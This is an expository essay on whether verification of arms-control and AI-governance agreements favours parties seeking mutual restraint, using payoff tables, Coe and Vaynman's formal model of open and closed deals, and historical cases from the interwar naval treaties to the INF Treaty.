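# Why Verification Tends to Favor Parties Seeking Agreement over Parties Seeking Advantage, and When It Does Not

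## What is verification, and who is said to gain from it?

Verification means judging whether a party is keeping a commitment, using evidence beyond that party's word. It matters most between rivals. For example, two states may each be building missiles they would rather not pay for. Each would accept a cap if it could be sure the other would keep to it, but neither can see inside the other's factories. Each therefore concludes that a cap would bind only the honest side, and both keep building.

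Writers on arms control, and more recently on artificial intelligence, conclude from cases like this one that better ways of checking compliance mostly help parties that want mutual restraint and mostly hurt those that hope to get ahead by breaking their word. The opposing worry is that anything that proves compliance may also expose weaknesses, so checking can give the stronger side a further advantage.

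Game theorists write the missile problem as a table of payoffs, a version of the prisoner's dilemma. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher is better. Mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, and an arms race is worth 2. A state that cheats while the other keeps the limit gets 6 and leaves the other with 0. In the lower two rows, the states can check on each other and catch a lone cheat three times in four. Detection comes early enough for the honest state to start building again, so both end up back in the arms race.

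| | B keeps the limit | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| No checking: A keeps the limit | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| No checking: A cheats | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |
| With checking: A keeps the limit | 4, 4 | 1.5, 3 |
| With checking: A cheats | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

Without checking, A does better by cheating whatever B does. A gets 6 rather than 4 if B keeps the limit, and 2 rather than 0 if B cheats. B faces the same payoffs, so both cheat and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both kept the limit. With checking, cheating on an honest B gives A a one-in-four chance of 6 and a three-in-four chance of 2. That averages 3, less than the 4 A gets by keeping the limit. In general, if *p* is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating on an honest partner yields an average of 6 − 4*p*, so the limit can hold once *p* reaches one half.

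None of the parties in this example has come to care more about the others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, which deals with agents built on language models, contains a more general result of the same kind. In games with an outcome that every player strictly prefers to some equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone), selfish players can reach the preferred outcome if any one of four cooperation mechanisms is in place.

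The table also shows that the gain is modest. Checking makes agreement possible but not certain, because A still prefers to cheat if it expects B to cheat (2 against 1.5), so the arms race remains a stable outcome. Detection also helps only if A can respond to it. If A discovers the hidden missiles only after B has finished them, or has no answer to them, the payoffs in the lower half of the table revert to those in the upper half. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes the point for rivals who deal with each other repeatedly. Their cooperation can last if each can detect the other's cheating and expects to be punished for its own in later rounds. States therefore need enforcement as well as verification, and quick detection can make up for a good deal of impatience.

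### Judging and watching

In official definitions, verification ends in a judgement. A panel of government experts reporting to the United Nations (2007) described it as collecting, collating and analysing information in order to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. Compliance is conduct that meets those obligations. Monitoring means gathering the evidence for that judgement. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and the London research centre VERTIC, describes monitoring as a part of verification that devices or human inspectors may carry out. Some authors use the terms more loosely, including Harack and colleagues, who use "verification" to cover monitoring and reporting too.

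Monitoring should be distinguished from judgement, because monitoring can improve while the judgement stays as hard as before. Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would need visits to suspicious sites. Khrushchev proposed three a year and Washington asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, argues that each number reflected how much doubt that government would accept, rather than a technical finding. The two governments disagreed about other things as well, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

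*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party "greater confidence" that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. The definition refers to greater confidence because some doubt always remains. UNIDIR adds that an imperfect system can still deter cheating, since a state that cheats can never be sure how long it will go undetected. An outsider can check a promise to keep certain objects in certain places by looking for the traces it leaves, but no system can verify an intention, because a promise to mean well leaves no traces.

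A state can open a declared site and count what is there, but showing that no undeclared site exists is far harder. This is one reason treaties use two kinds of monitoring.

Unilateral monitoring means watching another party without its cooperation. If two neighbours who share a well agree to stop watering their lawns during a drought, one can look over the fence to see whether the other's grass is green. States do the same with satellites and spies, and treaties call the lawful part of this "national technical means". Cooperative monitoring needs the watched party's permission, as when one neighbour lets the other read the water meter. Between states, it includes on-site inspections, agreed overflights and exchanges of data. The two kinds complement each other, since a satellite may find a site that a declaration left out, and an inspector can look under a roof that blocks the satellite's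 view.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) build a formal model of arms-control deals around the distinction between closed deals, which rely on unilateral monitoring alone, and open deals, which also use cooperative monitoring. Closed deals suit things that are hard to hide. In the interwar years, for example, the great powers limited the building of capital ships, the largest warships, without inspectors, because they could reliably check compliance through espionage.

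Somebody who reads the water meter every day learns whether the neighbour is keeping the bargain, but also learns which weeks the house stands empty. A glance over the fence mostly avoids this drawback. Collateral information is whatever monitoring reveals beyond the question of compliance. Much of the argument over who gains from verification is about how much collateral information there is and who gets to use it.

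### What the claim says

The claim is that better checking raises the value of mutual restraint more than it raises the value of getting ahead. In the table, a state that signs and keeps its word can expect 0 without checking, because its rival's best reply is to cheat. With checking it can expect 4, provided that both sides expect the limit to hold. Checking lowers the payoff for a state that signs and then cheats on an honest partner from 6 to 3. The claim would still hold if the cheating state gained something from inspections, as long as the honest state gained more.

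Versions of this argument are common. UNIDIR observed in 2003 that a credible verification system gives countries a reason to sign a treaty, and may put off the few that do not intend to honour it. Harack and colleagues conclude that it is generally in states' interest to get better at verifying agreements. They point to the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic deals and eventually made possible the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, apply the reasoning to AI as a verification tool. They argue that some agreements that every decision-maker would be happy with fail because the parties do not trust each other to comply. AI systems might provide that assurance, for instance as arms inspectors that do not leak secrets.

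Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn, though, that tools that help people coordinate could also help a small clique gain and hold power at everyone else's expense. The claim that verification favors those seeking agreement is about the parties to a deal, not the people outside it. Two firms fixing prices would welcome a reliable way to check each other's invoices, but it would help them keep overcharging their customers.

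The claim is harder to refute than two ideas often associated with it: that more information is always good, and that verification creates the wish to agree. The claim requires only information about compliance, and other information can do harm. The UN panel itself wanted a balance between the needs of verification and legitimate security and commercial secrets. Daley denies that verification creates the wish to agree in the case of AI, writing that it "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists."

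The history of two weapons treaties supports Daley's view, and suggests that parties who want to agree can sometimes do so without verification. States spent decades working out how to verify the Chemical Weapons Convention before they would conclude it. Yet they accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol, partly because, according to Harack and colleagues, the great powers thought secret violations unlikely to threaten them seriously. How much checking a deal needs seems to depend on how much harm a hidden breach would do. UNIDIR holds that successful verification may increase trust between the parties more generally, but that trust comes from agreements already working, so it cannot explain why states signed the first one.

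### Two kinds of party, usually in one body

A party seeking agreement would accept limits if it could be sure that its rival kept them too. A party seeking advantage wants to come out ahead by cheating, exploiting what it learns from monitoring, or obtaining unequal limits. These terms describe aims in a particular negotiation and don't describe whole countries or firms well.

France between the world wars sought both agreement and advantage. According to Coe and Vaynman, it insisted on inspections as part of any broad limit on arms because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany would stay militarily inferior. France sincerely wanted verification, but it wanted it in order to preserve an unequal result. An AI company might likewise want every laboratory to test its models before release, and prefer tests that its competitors find expensive. Ministries and departments within one government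 may also have conflicting aims.

Harack and colleagues design verification for states that try to demonstrate their own compliance while also looking for ways around the checks. They borrow the term "covert adversary" from cryptography for an actor that follows the rules only to the extent that it might be caught breaking them. Coe and Vaynman argue that with sufficient monitoring, it no longer matters whether a state has aggressive aims, because the other side would detect cheating at once and respond. If that is right, verification has to make keeping the limit the better choice even for a state willing to cheat, but it does not have to identify which states those are.

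### Where the claim could fail

An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it, a problem the literature calls the transparency–security trade-off. To include this in the table, suppose that inspections give A information about B's defences worth an extra *c* to A if it breaks the deal. Cheating on an honest B then yields 3 + *c*, which again beats the 4 from restraint if *c* is greater than 1, even though the checks catch cheats as often as before. Honest states can foresee this, and UNIDIR's remark about who stays away from verified treaties covers states that merely fear the intrusion as well as those that mean to cheat. Engineers hope to reduce *c* through structured transparency, in which a chosen party learns the answer to an agreed question and nothing else.

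The claim also assumes that both sides can check equally well. UNIDIR describes a rule of reciprocity in arms control: each party would like to look as deeply as possible into the others' affairs, but usually has to accept the same scrutiny in return. However, the parties may not have equal control over the satellites, sensors and computer chips used for checking. If A catches B's cheating three times in four, and B catches A's only once in four, then A gets 5 by cheating on an honest B, and the limit restrains only B. A state may also be unable to trust instruments in its own country if somebody else designed them. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, so a state asked to rely on a checking mechanism inside such a chip would struggle to rule out a hidden second purpose.

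Finally, the parties may not want the same limit, or one of them may want none. Suppose A expects to win the arms race, so that racing is worth 5 to A instead of 2. Even perfect detection would not persuade A to accept a limit, since the worst that detection can do is return A to a race A prefers to restraint. Daley sees this possibility in AI if a large enough lead confers a lasting and decisive advantage, because the side that is behind may then welcome monitoring while the leader has no reason to join. Daley thinks Washington and Beijing might accept some limited monitoring of each other if the leader doubts that its lead will last.

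## Why would checking help those who want agreement?

The usual explanation for the rarity of arms control is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman accept that states have this fear but doubt that it explains much by itself, because weapons programmes are easier to verify than most other things governments conceal. A government can prove that a factory is not making missiles by letting its rival's inspectors walk through it, but it has no easy way to prove how hard it would fight. Their model gives the conditions under which such monitoring is good enough for a deal to hold.

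### One state watches and the other may arm

In the model, two states, A and B, have a long-running dispute over something they can divide, such as territory or influence. The whole is worth 1 in each period, and whatever share one state gains, the other loses. A moves first. It can fight, which ends the game, or offer B a share. Fighting stands for any expensive way of protecting A's position, including invasion, sanctions and an arms build-up by A. If B accepts, it then decides whether to pay for an attempt to arm. If the attempt succeeds, it becomes public at once, and B can demand a larger share from then on. If it fails, A may or may not notice it, and B can try again.

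In a deal, B agrees not to arm, and A agrees to give B more than B could get otherwise. If A catches B arming, or if A cuts B's share, the deal ends and both go back to what they would have done without a deal. The right-hand column of the table gives made-up values for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor: how much a gain next period counts against the same gain now | 0.9 |
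| 1/(1 − δ) | Total value of the disputed thing over all periods | 10 |
| λ | Chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period | 0.1 |
| *k* | Cost to B of each attempt | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that A detects a failed attempt | to be found |
| *V*ᴬ, *V*ᴮ | What A and B can each expect without a deal | 6.5 and 3 |
| *W*ᴮ | What B can expect once it has armed | 8 |
| *S* | Surplus from a deal: the total value minus *V*ᴬ and *V*ᴮ | 0.5 |

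In a closed deal, A has to watch without B's cooperation. Coe and Vaynman prove that such a deal is possible if, and only if,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W*ᴮ − *V*ᴮ) − *k*

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. An attempt has a chance λ of raising B's payoff from *V*ᴮ, what it would get if the deal collapsed, to *W*ᴮ. The gain arrives a period later, so B discounts it by δ, and B must give up *k* to make the attempt.

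The left side is the penalty B risks. *S*, the whole surplus, is the most A can offer B as a reward for complying, because A would do better with no deal than by giving away more. A can take the reward back only if it learns that B has cheated, which happens if the attempt succeeds (probability λ) or if the attempt fails and A detects it (probability τ(1 − λ)).

### How good the watching has to be

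In the example, B would certainly try to arm if there were no deal. Each attempt uses up 0.2 and brings an expected gain of 0.45, which is a one-in-ten chance of moving from 3 to 8, discounted by a tenth. If A tolerated this, B's repeated attempts would use up about 1.05 on average before one succeeded, leaving 8.95 for the two states to share. A can get 6.5 by fighting and B will not settle for less than 3. Together they require 9.5, which is more than the 8.95 available, so A fights. The fight destroys 0.5 of the original 10, the surplus that a deal would save.

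B's temptation is 0.45 minus 0.2, or 0.25. The penalty on the left side is 0.045 + 0.405τ, which reaches 0.25 when τ is about 0.51. A therefore needs a slightly better than even chance of noticing a failed attempt in each period. At that rate, if B kept trying, it would have less than a one in five chance of arming before A caught it.

If A monitors B poorly, B can take the reward for good behaviour and keep trying to arm, because it usually loses only *k* when an attempt fails. A would then have to offer a very large reward to make honesty the better choice for B. The next table shows the smallest total that would keep B honest at different levels of detection, and what that leaves for A, which can always get 6.5 by fighting.

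| Chance of detection per period | Least that keeps B honest | Left for A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.85 | 6.15 | A prefers to fight |
| 0.51 | 3.50 | 6.50 | A deal is just possible |
| 0.75 | 3.36 | 6.64 | Deal |
| 1.00 | 3.28 | 6.72 | Deal |

Both states need detection to reach 0.51, but their interests diverge beyond that point. In the deal in Coe and Vaynman's proof, A offers B just enough to keep B honest, so A gets the whole benefit of any further improvement in detection. B still does better than the 3 it would get from fighting, but its share shrinks as detection improves. A state in B's position therefore has a reason to want checking that is good enough for a deal but no better, even if it intends to comply. The model also allows other divisions of the surplus, and B could insist on one of them if it had more bargaining power.

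The threshold depends heavily on what B could win. If an armed B could expect 9 instead of 8, A would need a detection chance of 0.73. Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less watching than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter far more when the other side has none. They also conclude that a country with an advanced nuclear industry needs closer watching than a beginner, since its secret programme would probably succeed sooner. They expect a closed deal to work less well for cyber weapons than for warships, partly because cyber weapons are harder to tell apart from civilian products.

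### When cheating is very tempting

Suppose arming would let B take almost all of the 10. A would then need about a 0.95 chance of detecting it. Spies and satellites might never give A that chance, but B can by opening its territory, in the extreme case by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time without notice. Coe and Vaynman show that as long as monitoring reveals nothing else that would help A in a fight, some level of openness always makes a deal possible without requiring perfect monitoring, however much B could gain by cheating.

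A may have good reason to sign a deal even if B can arm quickly and A can respond only slowly. Coe and Vaynman argue that A should compare the deal with its position without one, in which B would arm just as quickly and A would respond just as slowly. If A learns of cheating the moment it starts, signing leaves A no worse off militarily, and both sides save the expense of arming and of responding to it for as long as the deal lasts.

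The argument requires A to notice quickly. If B's chance of success in the example is 0.2 a period instead of 0.1, its temptation rises to 0.70, while the penalty cannot exceed 0.45 even if A is certain to detect every attempt. B gets one try before A can react, and the gain from that try now outweighs the penalty. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming that periods are too short for much arming to happen in any one of them. If A could look and react twice as often, with B's costs and chances spread over the two halves of the period, a detection chance of about 0.83 each time would be enough to deter B. So the result holds for a prize of any size, as long as B cannot finish the weapon between one look and the next. Missile factories seem to fit that condition better than anything a small team could complete in a weekend.

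Both states in this model act out of self-interest. B would arm if it could do so unseen, and A pays B only because fighting would leave A worse off. Every gain for one in the dispute is a loss for the other, and their only shared interest is in not wasting the 0.5. Checking doesn't change their aims, but it removes the chance to collect payment for keeping a promise while secretly breaking it. On this account, whether a state seeks agreement depends mostly on how bad the alternative is and how likely it is that cheating will be caught.

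Some of the model's simplifications make verification look better than it is. In the model, A sometimes misses cheating but never accuses B falsely. In the test-ban talks of 1963, by contrast, an earthquake could look like an underground explosion, so a rule that ended the deal at the first alarm would sooner or later have ended a deal that both sides were keeping. Each state in the model also knows exactly what the other stands to gain or lose, while real governments have to guess.

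The example also assumes that only B can arm. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can each arm and watch the other. The main results survive, but a single surplus must now reward both states for restraint. If A's temptation and its chance of being caught were the same as B's, the surplus in the example would have to double, from 0.5 to 1, for a 0.51 chance of detection on each side to be enough. Mutual limits therefore require either better watching than one-sided limits do or the prospect of a more damaging war.

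### AI as the inspector

By this reasoning, anything that raises τ without revealing much else to A should make more deals possible. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, writing for the research organisation Forethought, hope AI inspectors will do this. They add that sufficiently robust AI systems might enforce some treaty provisions as well as check them. Such enforcement would matter in the model because the threat to end the deal deters B only if A carries it out.

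Their advice is mostly about timing. A verification tool is much more useful if it arrives before the dangerous capability it is meant to control, and when AI is advancing fast, a few months could determine which comes first. They suggest preparing training data and tests for such tools early, building usable interfaces, and getting the institutions that would use them ready. Developers can do much of this without anyone else's consent, whereas delaying a harmful technology often requires many actors to agree. A party that wants agreement can therefore start preparing for verification before its rival has shown any interest in a deal.

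Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that small cliques could use the same tools. The risk follows from the inequality, because *S* leaves out outsiders' losses. A reliable checking system could assure the members of a coup plot, or of a cartel of AI companies, that none of them was breaking the agreement, and its confidentiality would hide the arrangement from anyone who might stop it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also worry that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort others with credible threats, or lock in important choices before people are wise enough to make them.

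Eric Drexler, in the newsletter *AI Prospects*, makes the more ambitious argument that AI changes what the great powers could agree on. *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) presents this argument as a table of payoffs. If both powers choose security based on defensive weapons, each gets 95. If one achieves domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both try for domination, each faces a gamble somewhere between those extremes. Drexler thinks governments end up with the gamble because they assume mutual security is technically impossible. Advanced AI could make it possible by designing and producing defensive weapons on a huge scale and by letting each side verify that the other's weapons were defensive.

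With these payoffs, very little checking would be enough. If the gamble is worth nothing on average, and a power that catches its rival cheating in time can return both to the gamble, then cheating on an honest partner is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection passes one in twenty. In the opening missile example, it had to reach one in two. The threshold is lower here because mutual security is worth 95. Drexler expects AI to create so much wealth that a conqueror would have little more to gain, but concedes in a footnote that the figure may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred territory. If mutual security were worth only 60 to a government that cared about such things, the required chance of detection would rise to two in five.

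*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, which Drexler published two weeks earlier, argues that no government can have good grounds to be confident that it will win. Experts disagree about what the next generation of AI will do, and laboratory results don't readily translate into military strength. Rivals may also have stolen more than anybody knows. Chinese hackers, for example, spent years undetected inside American infrastructure. A side that realized it was losing might take extreme measures, perhaps including nuclear ones. A cautious government would therefore look for arrangements that leave both sides secure, and Drexler proposes structured transparency as the way to check them.

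If uncertainty about who is ahead keeps both sides cautious, an inspection that revealed the leader could do harm. Drexler recognizes this risk and therefore wants selective openness, in which the two sides verify certain facts about their weapons and leave others obscure. But the argument assumes that uncertainty makes governments careful, when it can just as easily let hopeful governments believe they are winning.

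Drexler is more confident about the order in which the technologies will arrive. He expects AI's progress in coding and theorem proving to yield provably secure software first, then the verification systems that depend on it, and only later the factories and the defensive weapons. If he is right, states will be able to check one another's arsenals for some time before they can defend against those arsenals. Until then, they would still depend on deterrence and on how each would respond if it caught another cheating.

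### Arms control as a way to get ahead

Governments have often negotiated limits on weapons to gain an advantage over their rivals. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), by John Maurer, distinguishes treaties meant to bring about disarmament, to stabilize a military balance, and to secure an advantage. A state can do the last of these by imposing stricter limits on its rival than on itself, as the victors did to Germany at Versailles. It can also propose equal limits on whatever its rival does best. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States ten tons of battleships for every six allowed to Japan, but the Americans also agreed not to fortify their bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan the advantage near its own territory.

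Maurer's main case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles. Melvin Laird, Richard Nixon's defense secretary, and his deputy David Packard wanted twelve sites, and believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviets could build. But in August 1969 the first phase passed the Senate only because the vice-president broke a tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for more than two sites in the near future, and they began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same number. When Congress later seemed willing to pay for more, they pressed for four American sites to one Soviet site. Nixon and Henry Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equal limits, and the treaty allowed each side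 two sites.

Laird and Packard's opponents inside the government thought that missile defences made nuclear war more likely. Some of them wanted a complete ban, partly because it would cover testing too and leave the Soviets almost no way to cheat unseen. Laird and Packard wanted to go on testing so that the United States could build a larger system one day. To keep that option, they accepted a treaty that was harder to verify and a higher risk of Soviet cheating. The negotiators therefore had to define in technical terms what counted as a component, down to the power and aperture of search radars, instead of writing a simple prohibition.

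So the officials who hoped to win the competition preferred the treaty that was harder to check, while those who hoped to calm it preferred the easier one. This is one case inside one government, but it is what we would expect if verification mostly helps people who want restraint. The case also shows how much room a verified treaty can leave for people who want an advantage. Laird and Packard's side kept a working base and the right to do research, and obtained a withdrawal clause, which the United States invoked in 2001.

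Checking works against a state that hopes to gain by cheating, but does little against one that hopes to gain from the terms themselves. It may even help that state, because an unequal limit needs policing as much as an equal one. The deal in the worked example is itself unequal, since B stays unarmed while A keeps about twice as much of the disputed thing. Coe and Vaynman respond to this history by pointing out that even a government set on superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so ambition alone does not rule out a deal. That addresses whether such a state will sign, but the weaker side must still decide whether accepting a verified disadvantage is better than competing without a deal.

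### Rivals who want different things

Some critics think no deal exists that all the great powers would accept. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order while Russia and China want to replace it, and that no amount of transparency will reconcile them to an order they dislike. Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, cites the strategist Colin Gray's observation that arms control works best when it is needed least. For example, Britain and France would be easy partners for the United States, but it doesn't need a treaty with either.

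Parties with opposed aims can still make a deal, as A and B can in Coe and Vaynman's model, where they disagree about everything except the waste. Trachtenberg's conclusion follows only if there is also no surplus to share, which could well be true of real governments. Suppose that B thinks it would get 4 from a fight, not 3, while A still expects 6.5. Together they now expect 10.5 from a dispute worth 10. At least one of them must be wrong, but neither will accept a deal that looks worse than fighting, and a perfect inspector who reported only on compliance would not change that. Russian and Chinese leaders who believe that history is moving in their favor may be in this position, as may American leaders who believe the same of technology.

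Trachtenberg also argues that the Soviets used arms control to gain a one-sided advantage, with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as the main example. American officials hoped the treaty would discourage the Soviets from building large offensive forces, but the greatest Soviet build-up of weapons able to destroy American missiles came afterwards. Laird and Packard also planned to gain an advantage from the treaty, so officials on both sides may have signed because they expected their own position to improve over time. Maurer lists such differing forecasts among the ways rivals come to agree. Better checking of missile defences could not have prevented the build-up, since a state can keep to a limit while spending the savings on something else.

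Trachtenberg's evidence of cheating is weaker support for the view that arms control must fail, because Coe and Vaynman already assume in their model that B will cheat if it benefits from doing so. Russia broke the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the United States eventually withdrew. Withdrawal is the punishment in the model, but it came late. Trachtenberg complains that Washington was slow to call out Russian violations, and in the model such slowness does as much damage as poor detection. If A acted on only half of the secret attempts it detected, it would need to detect twice as many to have the same effect. In the worked example, the chance of detection would have to be 1.01, which is impossible, so there would be no deal however good the inspectors were.

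## When does checking reveal too much?

Coe and Vaynman find that enough openness always makes a deal possible, provided the inspectors learn nothing else that would help in a fight. Inspectors can seldom meet that condition, which creates the transparency–security trade-off. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, points out in its chapter *The technology of verification* that arms-control verification uses exactly the same instruments and techniques as military intelligence.

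In the model, when B opens up, A becomes more likely to notice if B tries to arm, but A's prospects in a fight may also improve while B's get worse. For the deal to hold, B has to be open enough that B wouldn't gain by cheating, but closed enough that A would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack. For some weapons, no level of openness meets both conditions.

### The two limits on openness

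An open deal has to meet two conditions. The first is the inequality from the closed deal with new values in it. Let *F*ᴬ and *F*ᴮ be what A and B can each expect from a fight that starts while B is open to inspection. If *F*ᴬ is higher than what A could get without a deal, A will respond to cheating by fighting at once, before B can shut the inspectors out. B therefore compares the prize for arming with *F*ᴮ:

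δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W*ᴮ − *F*ᴮ) − *k*

Here τ includes what the inspectors can detect, and *S* is the total value minus *F*ᴬ and *F*ᴮ.

The second condition concerns breaking the deal in plain view. A could attack while its inspectors are still in place, which is worth *F*ᴬ. B could send the inspectors home and then try to arm. A would know immediately, but it would have lost the chance to attack an open B. The deal has to be worth at least as much to each state as its own way out. Slightly rearranged, Coe and Vaynman's condition is

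*F*ᴬ + [λ*W*ᴮ + (1 − λ)*V*ᴮ − *k*/δ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

With the values from the worked example, the part in square brackets comes to 3.28. This matches the earlier minimum that keeps B honest when detection is certain, because nobody can expel inspectors in secret. Since the two states have 10 to share, the deal survives only if A expects no more than 6.72 from a fight. A already expects 6.5 when B is closed, so inspections can add only about 0.22 before the deal fails.

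Suppose satellites and spies alone give A a 0.2 chance of detecting a failed attempt to arm. A closed deal needs 0.51, so B would have to allow inspections. Let *a* be the amount that each unit of extra detection adds to A's prospects in a fight and subtracts from B's. If *a* is 0.5 and inspections raise the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.6, A's prospects rise from 6.5 to 6.7 and B's fall from 3 to 2.8.

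| *a* | Detection needed to deter B | Highest detection that is safe for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 1.00 | Deal at any level above 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 1.00 | Deal at any level above 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.64 | Deal only between 0.54 and 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.42 | No deal |

When *a* is 1, the inspections needed to deter B would raise A's prospects in a fight to 6.89. A would want at least that much and B would want 3.28, which together is more than the 10 available. By Corollary 3 in Coe and Vaynman's paper, where unilateral monitoring is too weak, a deal is possible if and only if the least openness that deters B is no greater than the most that is safe for B. These two limits meet when *a* is about 0.63, and beyond that no level of openness works. The openness needed for deterrence also rises slowly as *a* grows, because inspections leave B in a weaker position and a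 weaker B has more to gain from a successful weapon.

The deal can fail even if neither state has bad intentions. A fight would still destroy 0.5 that the two could have shared, and A might sincerely promise never to use what its inspectors learned. But once A has the information, nothing forces it to keep the promise, and B knows this in advance.

Even when a deal survives, collateral information shifts its terms. If inspections revealed nothing extra, A would insist on at least 6.5, leaving B at most 3.5. With *a* at 0.5 and detection at 0.6, A can threaten a fight worth 6.7 to it, leaving B at most 3.3. B still prefers that to the 3 it would get without a deal, but the inspections have given A more bargaining power without A having to attack.

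Coe and Vaynman also consider the case where both states can arm and both open up. If either state faces a severe trade-off, a mutual deal is ruled out, no matter how little the other has to hide.

### Which inspections give the most away

The size of *a* depends partly on what the treaty limits. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible bans. A ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs would require visits to reactors and enrichment plants, which are large, few and slow. A ban on turning freely produced material into bombs would require visits to many military bases, because the work is small, quick and easy to pass off as testing ordinary explosives. Inspectors would have to see far more of a country under the second ban to be equally sure it was complying.

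How much an inspection reveals also depends on the country. Where newspapers report on military affairs and private firms own the relevant factories, an inspector learns little new. A government that conceals the state of its economy and runs the factories through its army has much more to lose. The nuclear agreement between Iran and the United States, for example, provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but, according to Coe and Vaynman, none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a gap, but monitoring the bases might have given the United States a list of targets, and Iran might then have refused the whole agreement.

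American officials were making this kind of calculation by 1951, when the CIA assessed a proposal for the two superpowers to count and verify each other's forces. The agency tried to work out which side would gain more from what it called "collateral" information. Coe and Vaynman, who quote the report, say its conclusions were mixed. The United States would gain more in general because so much of Soviet life was closed to it, but the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" on atomic research, where its spies had the least information.

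### Counting battleships from the quayside

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships through the Washington and London naval treaties, without using inspectors, but they failed to limit their armies and air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what each limit would have required governments to reveal.

A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspaper readers could follow its progress and a rival had time to respond. The British Admiralty saw no need for inspections to find out how many ships a country had or how big their guns were. It accepted that small breaches of the tonnage limits might go unnoticed, but thought them unimportant because a large breach would soon be noticed.

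Soldiers and aircraft were harder to count. France could draft trained mechanics into its air force as soon as a war began, and any factory that built airliners could switch to bombers. A treaty could have avoided this problem by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic cost would have been enormous. The remaining option was inspection, which France insisted on. Inspection seems to have worked in Germany after 1919, where the victors imposed constant supervision, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that it did.

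Britain refused. Its stocks of war material had fallen so low that the Admiralty considered them tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard". For a similar reason, Americans did not want Japanese inspectors to study their defences in the Philippines.

The British case fits the model a little loosely. In the model, the danger comes from an inspecting state that attacks or arms. British ministers worried mainly about France, a friendly country that Britain had promised under the Treaty of Locarno to defend against Germany. Inspections would have shown the French that the promise was worth very little, and once they lost confidence in it, the system of guarantees that helped to keep the peace might have broken down.

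The episode also complicates the idea that verification favors whoever wants restraint. The government blocked inspection to protect a bluff, though it had no plan to cheat and did not want another arms race. A bluff of that kind matters most to a weak country.

### One X-ray machine at one factory

By the 1980s, the superpowers wanted to limit missiles that their satellites could not reliably count. Earlier treaties had covered missiles in fixed silos, but the Soviet SS-20 travelled on a mobile launcher and could move at night. Any agreement to abolish such missiles would need inspectors on the ground.

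The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", with nearly free access to any site connected with missiles. Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans wanted to study the overall strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons. Then American officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, including stealth technology, advanced radar and the industrial processes behind them. Some of them called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have entitled the Soviets to inspect a breakfast-cereal factory. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections. The United States eventually abandoned the proposal. William Burns, who directed its arms control agency, told Congress in 1988 that such inspections would have endangered American security unnecessarily.

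Moscow had meanwhile become more willing to accept inspections. Coe and Vaynman describe a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about inspections of conventional forces. Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, warned that foreigners would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions in Europe were. The politicians overruled him. They had come to believe that the army was mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would embarrass the generals but make little difference in a war. By 1987 the Americans were asking only to station inspectors at the gates of missile factories, while Soviet negotiators were offering to let them inside, though some of these offers were probably bluffs.

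The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It was the first treaty to reduce nuclear arms instead of capping them, as NTI's *INF Treaty* notes. It abolished both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Each could also keep inspectors permanently at the gates of one plant on the other's territory. The Americans monitored a plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and the Soviets monitored one at Magna, Utah.

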